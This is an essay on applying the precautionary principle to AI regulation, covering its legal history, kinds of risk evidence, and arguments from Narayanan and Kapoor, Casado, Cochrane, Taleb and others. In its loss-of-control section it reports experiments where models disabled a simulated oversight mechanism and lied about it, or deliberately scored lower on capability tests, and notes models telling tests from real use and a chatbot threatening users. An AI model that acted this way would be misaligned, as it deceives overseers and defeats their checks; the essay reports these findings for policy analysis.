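# The precautionary principle and AI risk: when regulators should wait for observed cases and when they should act on estimates

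## What the precautionary principle says and what kinds of evidence a regulator can have

Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. The principle developed in environmental law, where governments had to make decisions about pollutants before scientists agreed on their effects, and later spread to food safety, public health and trade. Its application to artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. Some AI systems have already caused harms that people can count. Some researchers also expect that future systems could cause a catastrophe, for which no record of past cases exists. A regulator (any public body that writes or enforces rules for a technology) therefore has to decide how much evidence, and what kind, to require before imposing a rule.

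The principle does not settle this by itself. It exists in several wordings, and they demand different things.

### From German clean-air law to the European Commission

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of how slowly governments reacted to fourteen hazards, traces the explicit principle to Germany in the 1970s, when forests were dying there and air pollution was one possible cause. The German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, means "foresight principle" as much as "precautionary principle". The principle entered the clean-air law of March 1974. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, the law's stated purpose is to protect against harmful effects on the environment and to prevent such effects from arising.

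German law separates those two tasks. *Precautionary principle*, a guide by Germany's federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes "danger prevention" as the duty to stop damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, while the extent, likelihood and causes of the damage are still unclear. The principle can then "legitimise or even demand" state action. Plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough, and the polluter then has to refute them. The response must be proportionate and can be as mild as a programme to collect information.

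The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), an official guide to using the principle, collects the international wordings that followed. These soon required less evidence. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states accepted that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act on certain persistent poisons even where no scientific evidence proved such a link.

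The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro that June. Principle 15 became the model for treaties on climate and biodiversity. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, an American conference centre, and wrote a much more demanding version. SEHN, the environmental network that convened the meeting, printed their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement has no legal force, but both campaigners and critics have treated it as the principle in its purest form. The Commission's guide came out two years later, partly to stop governments from using precaution as a disguise for protecting their own industries.

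| Text | How grave must the threat be? | Is action allowed or required? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying "cost-effective measures"; states apply this "according to their capabilities" | Principle 15 is silent on this |
| SEHN, Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Measures "should be taken" | Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
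| European Commission, 2000 | Reasonable grounds to fear effects that breach the level of protection the Community has chosen | Allowed; doing nothing may be "a response in its own right" | It depends on the product; the maker must prove safety in some fields, and regulators may extend this case by case |

Under Principle 15, a government facing a serious threat may not cite scientific uncertainty as its only reason for not acting, but it may still decline because a measure would cost too much. Writers on the subject call this the weak form of the principle, which permits action under uncertainty. The strong form requires action or makes the developer prove safety first. The Wingspread statement does both, and it also drops the Rio condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any new technology, since almost any involves some threat of harm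 and some uncertainty about cause and effect.

The European Commission's general position stayed closer to Rio, but it described European laws that apply the strong form in particular fields. A company that wants to sell a drug, a pesticide or a food additive must do the scientific work first, and the authorities may not approve the product, except for tests, until the risk can be evaluated with sufficient certainty. For most other goods, a consumer, an association or a public authority may have to show the danger. The Commission was willing to shift that burden to the manufacturer in particular cases but refused to do so as a general rule. One legal order can thus contain both forms, and much of the argument about AI is over whether advanced systems should be regulated like medicines or like ordinary goods.

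The same guide sets two conditions for precaution. Somebody must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as completely as they can and still be unable to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Once those conditions are met, neither missing proof of cause and effect nor the lack of a figure for the probability of harm should justify inaction. Regulators should consider even a minority view among scientists if its holders are credible.

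Any measure the regulator then takes must be proportionate to the level of protection the society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk, which the Commission thought rarely exists. A total ban may be excessive in some cases but the only possible response in others. The regulator must treat similar cases alike, and the measure should resemble those already in force for similar dangers that scientists understand better. The authorities must also compare the short- and long-term benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and may give public health more weight than money.

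The measure is also provisional. It lasts as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk remains too high for society to accept, and the authorities must review it as findings come in. The Commission set no fixed date for this review. World trade rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, which the Commission cites as a model, are stricter. They require a country that restricts a product on insufficient evidence to seek the missing evidence and reconsider the restriction within a reasonable time.

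### Repeated cases, models and conjecture

The Commission asked for a scientific evaluation but left its form fairly open. For AI, most of the disagreement is about what form the evaluation should take. The evidence for a risk can fall anywhere on a scale, and three points on that scale are useful to define.

Repeated-case evidence ranks highest. It consists of frequencies counted over many similar events, such as crashes per million miles. Insurers use it to price car policies. The method needs a reference class, which is a set of past events similar enough to the one an analyst wants to predict.

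A modelled estimate is a figure for the risk of a harm that has rarely or never been seen, calculated from a theory or simulation whose parts others can check. Toxicologists often use such estimates. To set a safe daily dose of a chemical, they test it on animals, convert the result by body weight, and apply a safety factor to allow for differences between species and between individuals. They can do this without counting human poisonings, and others can challenge each step. But cautious assumptions multiply. If each of three steps overstates the danger threefold, the final figure is 27 times too high. The European Commission acknowledged that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, and accepted this in exchange for some assurance against underestimating it.

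A conjectural estimate rests mainly on expert judgement, without a record of cases or a tested model to support it. The expert may be well informed and even right, but an outsider can check little except the expert's reasoning and reputation.

Many estimates mix the three, and an estimate can move up the scale as people test its parts. The Commission regarded safety factors and animal tests as ordinary prudence, part of any competent risk assessment. It reserved the precautionary principle for situations where scientists cannot extrapolate like this because they have no parameters for a model and only suspect the causal link. The principle therefore applies mostly towards the conjectural end of the scale, so under the Commission's approach the lack of a solid risk estimate is not in itself an objection to a precautionary rule.

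The word "uncertain" covers two conditions that call for different remedies. One is randomness, where the odds are known, or at least steady, but the outcome of any single case is unknown. Suppose a fleet of cars crashes twice per million miles on average. Over 10 million miles one would expect 20 crashes, and if crashes occur independently, the actual count will typically differ from that by four or five, which is more than a fifth. Over a billion miles one would expect 2,000, and the typical difference is about 45, or a little over 2 per cent. A regulator with a billion miles of records could therefore estimate the crash rate closely, though it still could not predict which trips would end in a crash.

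In the other condition, ignorance, nobody knows the odds, the mechanism, or perhaps even the full list of things that could happen, and counting more cases helps only if they are cases of the right thing. A weather forecaster with decades of records and a futurist with none may both give a 10 per cent chance, but the forecaster's number describes a frequency that others can check, while the futurist's describes a degree of belief. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), David Gee describes this with a ratio of knowledge to ignorance. He considers the precautionary principle particularly relevant where the ratio is low, as with emerging technologies.

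### Where three AI risks fall on the scale

Driverless-car crashes are among the AI risks for which regulators have the most observed evidence. Companies run driverless taxis on public roads, the cars make similar trips repeatedly, and crashes are reported. Analysts can compare the number of crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers, at least for the more common and less severe kinds of crash.

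AI help with cyberattacks is harder to classify. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. They found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort of an intrusion. Some counts of attacks have also risen steeply. According to a security report quoted in the review, ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87 per cent in one year.

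These counts do not show what share of cyberattacks AI caused. A rise may reflect AI, better detection or something else about the criminal market. For theft of data and passwords, Bengio and colleagues judged AI's contribution limited and probably secondary. A regulator considering restricting a model needs to know its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. That evidence has to come partly from tests, and the results are mixed. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another placed in the top 3 per cent of a high-school-level contest in 2025 but then solved nothing in a professional one. Cyberattacks therefore belong somewhere in the middle, because regulators have many documented cases but only a rough model of what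 AI changes.

Loss of control is close to the conjectural end. It refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires that the systems be capable of undermining human control, that they have a propensity to do so, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Researchers can test parts of this by experiment. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other trials, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after reading that a high score would restrict their use.

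Such experiments show that some ingredients of the scenarios exist. They do not yield a probability for a whole scenario, because nobody has a tested model of how the ingredients combine outside the laboratory, over long periods and against people trying to stop the AI. Experts therefore disagree, with some finding the scenarios implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. The review concluded that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities. AI has advanced a great deal since, so that conclusion is more likely to be out of date than the list of requirements.

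A further difficulty is that AI models, unlike chemicals, increasingly produce outputs that distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected for this reason. A clean test result is then weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and it becomes harder to move the risk up the scale by experiment.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator who acts on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (in statistics, a type I error or false positive) is restricting a technology that would have been safe. A missed danger (a type II error or false negative) is permitting a technology that turns out to be harmful. Given the same evidence, a regulator who requires less proof before acting will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and one who requires more proof will do the reverse. A regulator can reduce both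 kinds of error only by getting better evidence.

The European Environment Agency illustrates the choice with the London cholera outbreak of 1854, which killed about 500 people in one parish within ten days. The physician John Snow investigated 83 of the deaths and found that nearly all the victims had drawn water from a pump in Broad Street. He asked the authorities to disable it, and they removed its handle the next day. Snow had repeated cases but no accepted mechanism. Most medical opinion was against his theory that contaminated water spread cholera. The Royal College of Physicians had called it untenable, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium in Germany until thirty years later.

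His decision was also easier because a mistake would have done little harm. Some Londoners would have walked further for water for a few weeks, and then the authorities could have put the handle back. (The outbreak was already declining, so removing the handle also did less good than popular accounts suggest.) Few mistaken restrictions on AI would do so little harm. The same general-purpose systems that might help an attacker are used in medicine, science and education. A rule that holds them back causes real losses, which are hard to see because nobody records which treatments arrived late.

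### Acting too early and acting too late

Waiting usually gives regulators better evidence, but it can also make a technology harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know which change to make. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible and proceeding in small steps, so that mistakes would do little harm and people could learn from them.

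Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The review does not recommend one over the other.

Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues also worry that bad rules will become entrenched. Once a licensing system or a testing standard has staff, consultants and companies that have already paid to comply, it can outlive the reasons for it. The Commission insists that measures be provisional, but this helps only if somebody actually reviews them and research produces new evidence to consider.

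Writers on AI take four main positions on when a regulator should act. Some hold that a rule with large costs needs evidence of observed harm, and that estimates of unseen dangers justify at most research and monitoring. Others answer that a grave enough threat, especially an irreversible one, justifies binding rules before there is proof. A third group, taking a more economic view, wants the regulator to weigh the likely losses from a false alarm against those from a missed danger in each case, without giving priority to avoiding either error. A fourth group favors rules that would be worth having whether the true risk is large or small, and that produce the missing evidence as they operate.

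## The view that costly rules need evidence of observed harm

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have set out this view in detail. They want governments to prepare for AI risks, but they oppose restrictions on developing or releasing AI that are based on some experts' view that it might wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start with the probabilities those experts give. If Narayanan and Kapoor put the chance of aliens landing within ten years at 80 per cent, readers would ask for evidence before acting. They think people forget to ask for it with AI because most probabilities people come across rest on some sound method, and a guess written as a percentage looks much the same.

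Policymakers who act on a forecast impose the consequences on other people, so they must be able to explain the number, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. Someone who offers odds on a horse race, by contrast, owes nobody an explanation, because listeners can ignore the odds.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by subjective judgement.

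Induction means reasoning from past cases, so it needs a reference class, and choosing one always involves some judgement. This does little harm for car accidents, where a different set of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent. The choice matters more for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends the method even for a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, because one can treat it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much further from anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

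Deduction means calculating the risk from a model of how the world works. This is possible even for a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed, such as a large asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the result. Their standard is therefore a little looser than "observed harm", because they allow a modelled estimate if its parts are well supported. They find no such model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain, and then making further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate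 of this kind would give no information about loss of control.

That leaves subjective judgement. A forecaster without a reference class or a model can still give a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. They looked at the reasons participants gave in a long forecasting tournament on extinction, where the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Few used quantitative models. Some speculated that an AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but doubt that experts do it better than anyone else. Policymakers also cannot identify the best forecasters by their record, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

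People also interpret the same estimate differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

These objections are strong reasons to distrust the estimates, but weaker reasons to think the danger is small. If nobody can show whether 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent is the better estimate, the low figure is as hard to defend as the high one. It may also be too strict to demand a reference class for the whole event. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident that has never happened by dividing it into steps for which they have records, such as a valve sticking and a backup pump failing. Researchers have so far tested only some of the steps in a loss of control over AI.

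The European Commission's guide also allows regulators to take precautions without a numerical estimate of the probability of harm. To reject a precautionary rule, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument about what a government may impose on people when it cannot say how likely the harm is.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Their argument draws on the principle in liberal political theory that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Justification matters more when a rule is costly, and more still when the costs fall unevenly. Their example is a limit on open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Such a limit would deprive people and companies of useful models, and the government would have to justify the loss to them with a forecast that it cannot explain.

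In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that cost-benefit analysis has no good way to account for violations of this principle. Requiring a licence to develop a model and paying for better defences might have equal net benefits, but only the licence restricts anyone's freedom. They also say that the principle influences people in practice. Some opponents of SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, were companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who joined them did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

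The principle that governments should not impose rules based on beliefs people can reasonably reject is easiest to accept for beliefs about religion or the good life. If it also applied to disputed predictions, it would rule out much of what governments ordinarily do. Central banks, for example, raise interest rates because of inflation forecasts that respectable economists reject, and few people think this is illegitimate. The principle also leaves out the people a rule would protect. Someone who fears that advanced AI could kill her may reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and nobody has asked for her consent to the risk either.

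Her worry is widely shared. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Opinion polls cannot show that a danger is real, since a majority can be as wrong about a technology as a forecaster. But they make it hard to present restrictions as the wish of a small group of believers imposed on everyone else.

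### Small probabilities of enormous losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when a government puts an extinction estimate into an expected-value calculation. The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, adds up the products for each policy, and picks the policy with the best total. If 8 billion people are at risk, a 1 per cent chance of extinction counts the same as 80 million certain deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance still counts as 800,000. Almost any figure a forecaster might choose would then support drastic measures, so the choice of policy would depend mostly on the size of the stake and very little on the evidence.

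The effect is more extreme if the analyst counts everyone who might be born in the future. The loss is then practically unlimited, so any probability above zero makes AI risk everybody's first priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. A standard reply to Pascal also applies here. Restricting AI might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a defence against a future pandemic. That loss would be equally large, so the same calculation supports opposite policies, and regulators can't use it to choose between them.

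This is a good reason not to base policy on infinite stakes. It is a weaker answer to people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent, because those probabilities are not negligible. Households insure against fires that are far less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor have to answer these people with their first argument, that nobody has grounds for saying 5 per cent.

### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

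During the dispute over SB 1047, seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement that many opponents of AI regulation have since cited. The researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks might do more harm than good.

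They defined neither phrase, but judging by their other recommendations, they evidently did not consider every legal duty placed on an AI company "highly committal". They supported transparency requirements for advanced models and thought a public or official registry of capable models might help. They wanted laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted warning systems in place before those models caused devastation.

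One proposed blueprint would match possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely a finding was could still agree on what to do if it came. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that because nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe, people who ask for more evidence should say which earlier finding would be enough. For example, finding that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons might trigger a duty to keep it away from terrorists. The essay warned that people who refuse to name any trigger may simply want no regulation.

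This is a reasonable test, but the statement only partly meets it, because it called for a blueprint without supplying one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found the statement's four milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. The first milestone was a taxonomy of risks, although other researchers had already published one that covered the field. If nobody defines when a milestone has been reached, opponents of regulation can always say that there is not enough evidence yet.

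Casper and his co-authors also pointed out that five of the statement's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not list. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs, which future AI rules might affect. The original version gave only academic affiliations. In October 2024 the seventeen authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the statement reflected their personal views, but they did not specify who had which ties.

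Readers should have had this information from the start, particularly in a document addressed to policymakers, but it does not refute the argument. Twelve signatories were not on the list, and several of the recommendations would have made work for the companies concerned. The omission matters most where readers have to take the statement on trust, as with the "high standard", which it leaves undefined and relies on experts to recognise.

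### Marginal risk as a condition for new law

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers study the marginal risk of AI models, meaning the risk they add compared with existing tools such as search engines. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), cited Bommasani and colleagues to support his argument that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to earlier computer systems. A year earlier, in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), he had complained to the US Senate that people were predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data".

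Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than they do. He means a new class of risk that forces a basic change in policy, as internet worms did when computers first became widely connected. He thought nothing comparable had appeared with AI. Many people had called GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Commentators had also predicted that faked videos would distort the 2024 American election, and he knew of no meaningful case. Casado invests in technology companies, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he "clearly" had a bias and should have a voice in the debate without driving it.

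Casado's examples were false alarms, and they are a good reason to discount similar warnings in future. Comparing AI with existing tools also stops regulators from blaming it for dangers that already existed. But each new model soon becomes an existing tool. Suppose ten successive models each make an attacker 10 per cent more effective than the one before. No single release adds much, but after the tenth the attacker is about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. A regulator who measures marginal risk therefore has to compare every model with the same starting point, which Casado does not discuss.

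### Watching closely and reacting fast

A newer version of the view puts less weight on proof and more on speed. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by an engineer who writes as prof serious, accepts codes, standards and even criminal penalties where engineers have a credible technical account of how something fails, but objects to rules that rest on conjecture about what AI might become. It argues that if uncertainty justifies a restriction, and the restriction prevents the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, the restriction never loses its justification. Rules can also shape the technology itself, and engineers may need years to undo design choices they made to comply with a law, even though a legislature can repeal the law much faster.

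The author proposes an observatory as the alternative. Its staff would have access to data on how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and hear from anyone affected. They could also go directly to authorities with the power to quickly order a change to a system or restrict a use. The author explicitly allows those authorities to act on test results and near misses, before anyone is hurt.

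This answers the crudest objection to the view, which is that it requires people to die before regulators act. The plan also needs more legislation than it may seem to, because companies are unlikely to hand over embarrassing data unless they are obliged to, and an authority can restrict a product within days only if a legislature has already given it the power. In the Transformer essay's scenario, new legislation takes a further 24 months after a warning sign appears. The plan therefore works for harms that give some warning and grow slowly enough for officials to catch them, probably including fraud and unreliable medical advice, but it would not work for a sudden and irreversible harm.

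Near misses have become much easier to find since 2024. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe experiments by AI companies in summer 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved. According to a news report they cite, the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law should cover development and testing as well as products on sale.

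A regulator who insists on observed harm could now accept that conclusion, at least for rules on how companies isolate and supervise their tests. Casado's 2024 remark that the discussion of marginal risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals" no longer describes the evidence on cyberattacks. The incidents still don't establish a probability of extinction, so they don't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument.

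### Opposing costly restrictions and opposing nearly all new rules

People who ask for evidence first differ widely on what they would allow in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would allow quite a lot, support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that their argument also allows for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

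Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but less so where a milder measure would work. To guard against biological attacks, for example, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They regard export controls on computer chips as modest. They consider licences for model releases and limits on open models much more extraordinary, and doubt that these would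 gain more than a few months before others caught up.

In 2024, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, took an intermediate position in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*. The paper rejects general precautionary rules for systems like ChatGPT and recommends regulating specific applications case by case. Casado's firm, a16z, later took a similar position in *How Should AI Be Regulated*. The firm wants authorities to enforce existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law against people who misuse AI, and to add new laws only where existing ones fall short and someone has clearly defined the marginal risk.

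The economist John Cochrane takes the strictest version of this view. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he said that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He saw no market failure in AI and said governments could react to problems "if and when they occur", as he thinks they did with aircraft. He feared that officials who had to approve models before release would use that power to censor them. He doubted that even research on the economic effects of AI needed more support.

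Cochrane was answering an open letter mainly about jobs, and his advice has some merit there. Statisticians count employment every month, job losses usually build up over time, and governments can compensate the people affected. He extended the same advice to cyberattacks and to dangers nobody has thought of yet, where the harm may go unmeasured, come suddenly or be impossible to compensate.

### Who has to prove what

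Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2024 essay that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in a comment whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", and how anyone could be confident about what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it.

The objection is partly right, but Narayanan and Kapoor do give reasons in their later work for thinking that restrictions could backfire. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, and fewer outside researchers will be able to study it. The worms that spread through Microsoft Windows when most computers ran it are a loose precedent. But a plausible mechanism and a loose analogy don't show how often restrictions backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind of support inadequate when others use it to predict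 catastrophe. By their own standard, they can say only that restrictions might backfire, not that they probably would.

Their position can survive without the stronger claim, but it then depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a footnote they call the burden "asymmetric", meaning that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates and people who want to leave things alone need not. This is an attractive starting point for a free society, and the law does something similar for most goods. For medicines and pesticides, though, European law puts the burden on the maker, and few people regard that as tyranny. Which products belong in that group is a political choice that a general presumption in favour of liberty does not settle. The summer's cyberattacks also complicate the picture of a free developer and a meddling state, because the owners of the attacked systems had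 not consented to the risk.

Who holds the evidence also matters. Casper and colleagues write that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read it out in court. If the regulator has to prove harm and developers have no duty to look for it or report it, companies have an incentive not to investigate.

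For this reason, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring tests or reports. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support several process rules, can largely agree. Cochrane's version of the view is harder to defend on this point, because he would wait for evidence of harm without requiring the people best placed to find that evidence to look for it.

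## The view that grave threats justify rules before proof

People who want binding rules before there is proof argue that a society can learn from a car crash but not from human extinction or its own permanent collapse. They can accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasts and still reject their conclusion, because the evidence for some harms would arrive only with the disaster itself. A reader can accept any one of the main arguments for early rules without accepting the others.

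### How small risks of ruin add up

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) take the idea of "ruin" from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop, however good his next bet would have been. If every round carries the same small chance of losing everything, a gambler who never stops will eventually lose everything.

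If a technology has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Over two centuries it is about 13 per cent. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, which also leaves about a 37 per cent chance of survival after 10,000 exposures. They think people overlook how the risk accumulates because each exposure looks like a reasonable one-off, and anyone who accepts the first has no reason to refuse the next.

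In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers a regulator who assesses AI systems one by one. Each decision to build or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little risk and may bring real benefits in medicine or public services, so a precautionary rule would probably favour going ahead. Applied to all such decisions together, the same rule favours caution. The principle does not determine whether regulators should assess the decisions separately or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess them separately, given their record on climate change.

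Taleb and colleagues want near-certainty that an activity is safe if it could cause ruin, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. This rule is as strict as the Wingspread statement but covers far less. It applies only to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole connected system, and they leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would use that analysis for small numbers of nuclear reactors, because accident damage stays regional and scientists have studied it at length. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because these can cross with wild plants and spread irreversibly.

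Under this view, most AI harms would not justify rules before proof. A biased hiring program or a wrong diagnosis hurts people whom a regulator can count, and the company can withdraw the product. The case for early rules is stronger for software that copies itself from machine to machine, and for a single model that runs in many banks and power grids, where one fault would appear in all of them at once.

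Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a model call for more caution, although such doubts are usually taken as grounds for less. For example, engineers might expect a load of 20 tonnes on a bridge that collapses under anything above 30. If their errors follow a bell curve and are typically 3 tonnes, the chance of collapse is about 0.04 per cent. If the typical error is 6 tonnes, the chance is nearly 5 per cent, more than a hundred times as high, even though the expected load is the same. On this reasoning, someone who distrusts every forecast about AI should be more careful. Maior (2025), writing on the European Union's AI Act, favours precaution as a first approach to AI but expects growing uncertainty to make the principle inapplicable in practice.

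The arithmetic of ruin depends on the annual risk staying the same. If the 1 per cent risk fell by a twentieth every year, because engineers learned to build safer systems, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82 per cent. AI might also be dangerous mainly during one period of transition. In either case, the argument supports reducing the annual risk quickly, but not Taleb and colleagues' advice to treat ruin as inevitable whenever there is any risk of it. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, which raises the same problem as Pascal's wager. The argument that risk accumulates over time does not need that assumption, but it cannot establish how large the yearly risk from AI is.

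### Choosing the option with the least bad worst case

A different argument doesn't require probabilities. It uses a rule called maximin, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on this rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, one option leads to either getting $100 or getting shot, and the other leads to either getting $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone might take the first option if they knew the chance of getting shot was one in ten million, but they would be foolish to take it if they knew nothing about the odds.

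Maximin gives absurd advice in many situations, so Gardiner limits it with conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), lists these conditions and discusses AI as one of its cases. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and must face a worst case that is hard to accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

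AI comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the argument for this. His rule starts from the same missing numbers as their argument but can lead to the opposite conclusion. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks nobody has a basis for answering. But he also thinks total ignorance is rare in regulation, because officials can often say that a probability lies within some range. An agreed range of 1 to 5 per cent would give them something to calculate with, but the range for AI is still very wide.

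*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known, and recommends the second as a basis for the precautionary principle. A regulator who took this view could still justify precaution after researchers had worked out the probabilities.

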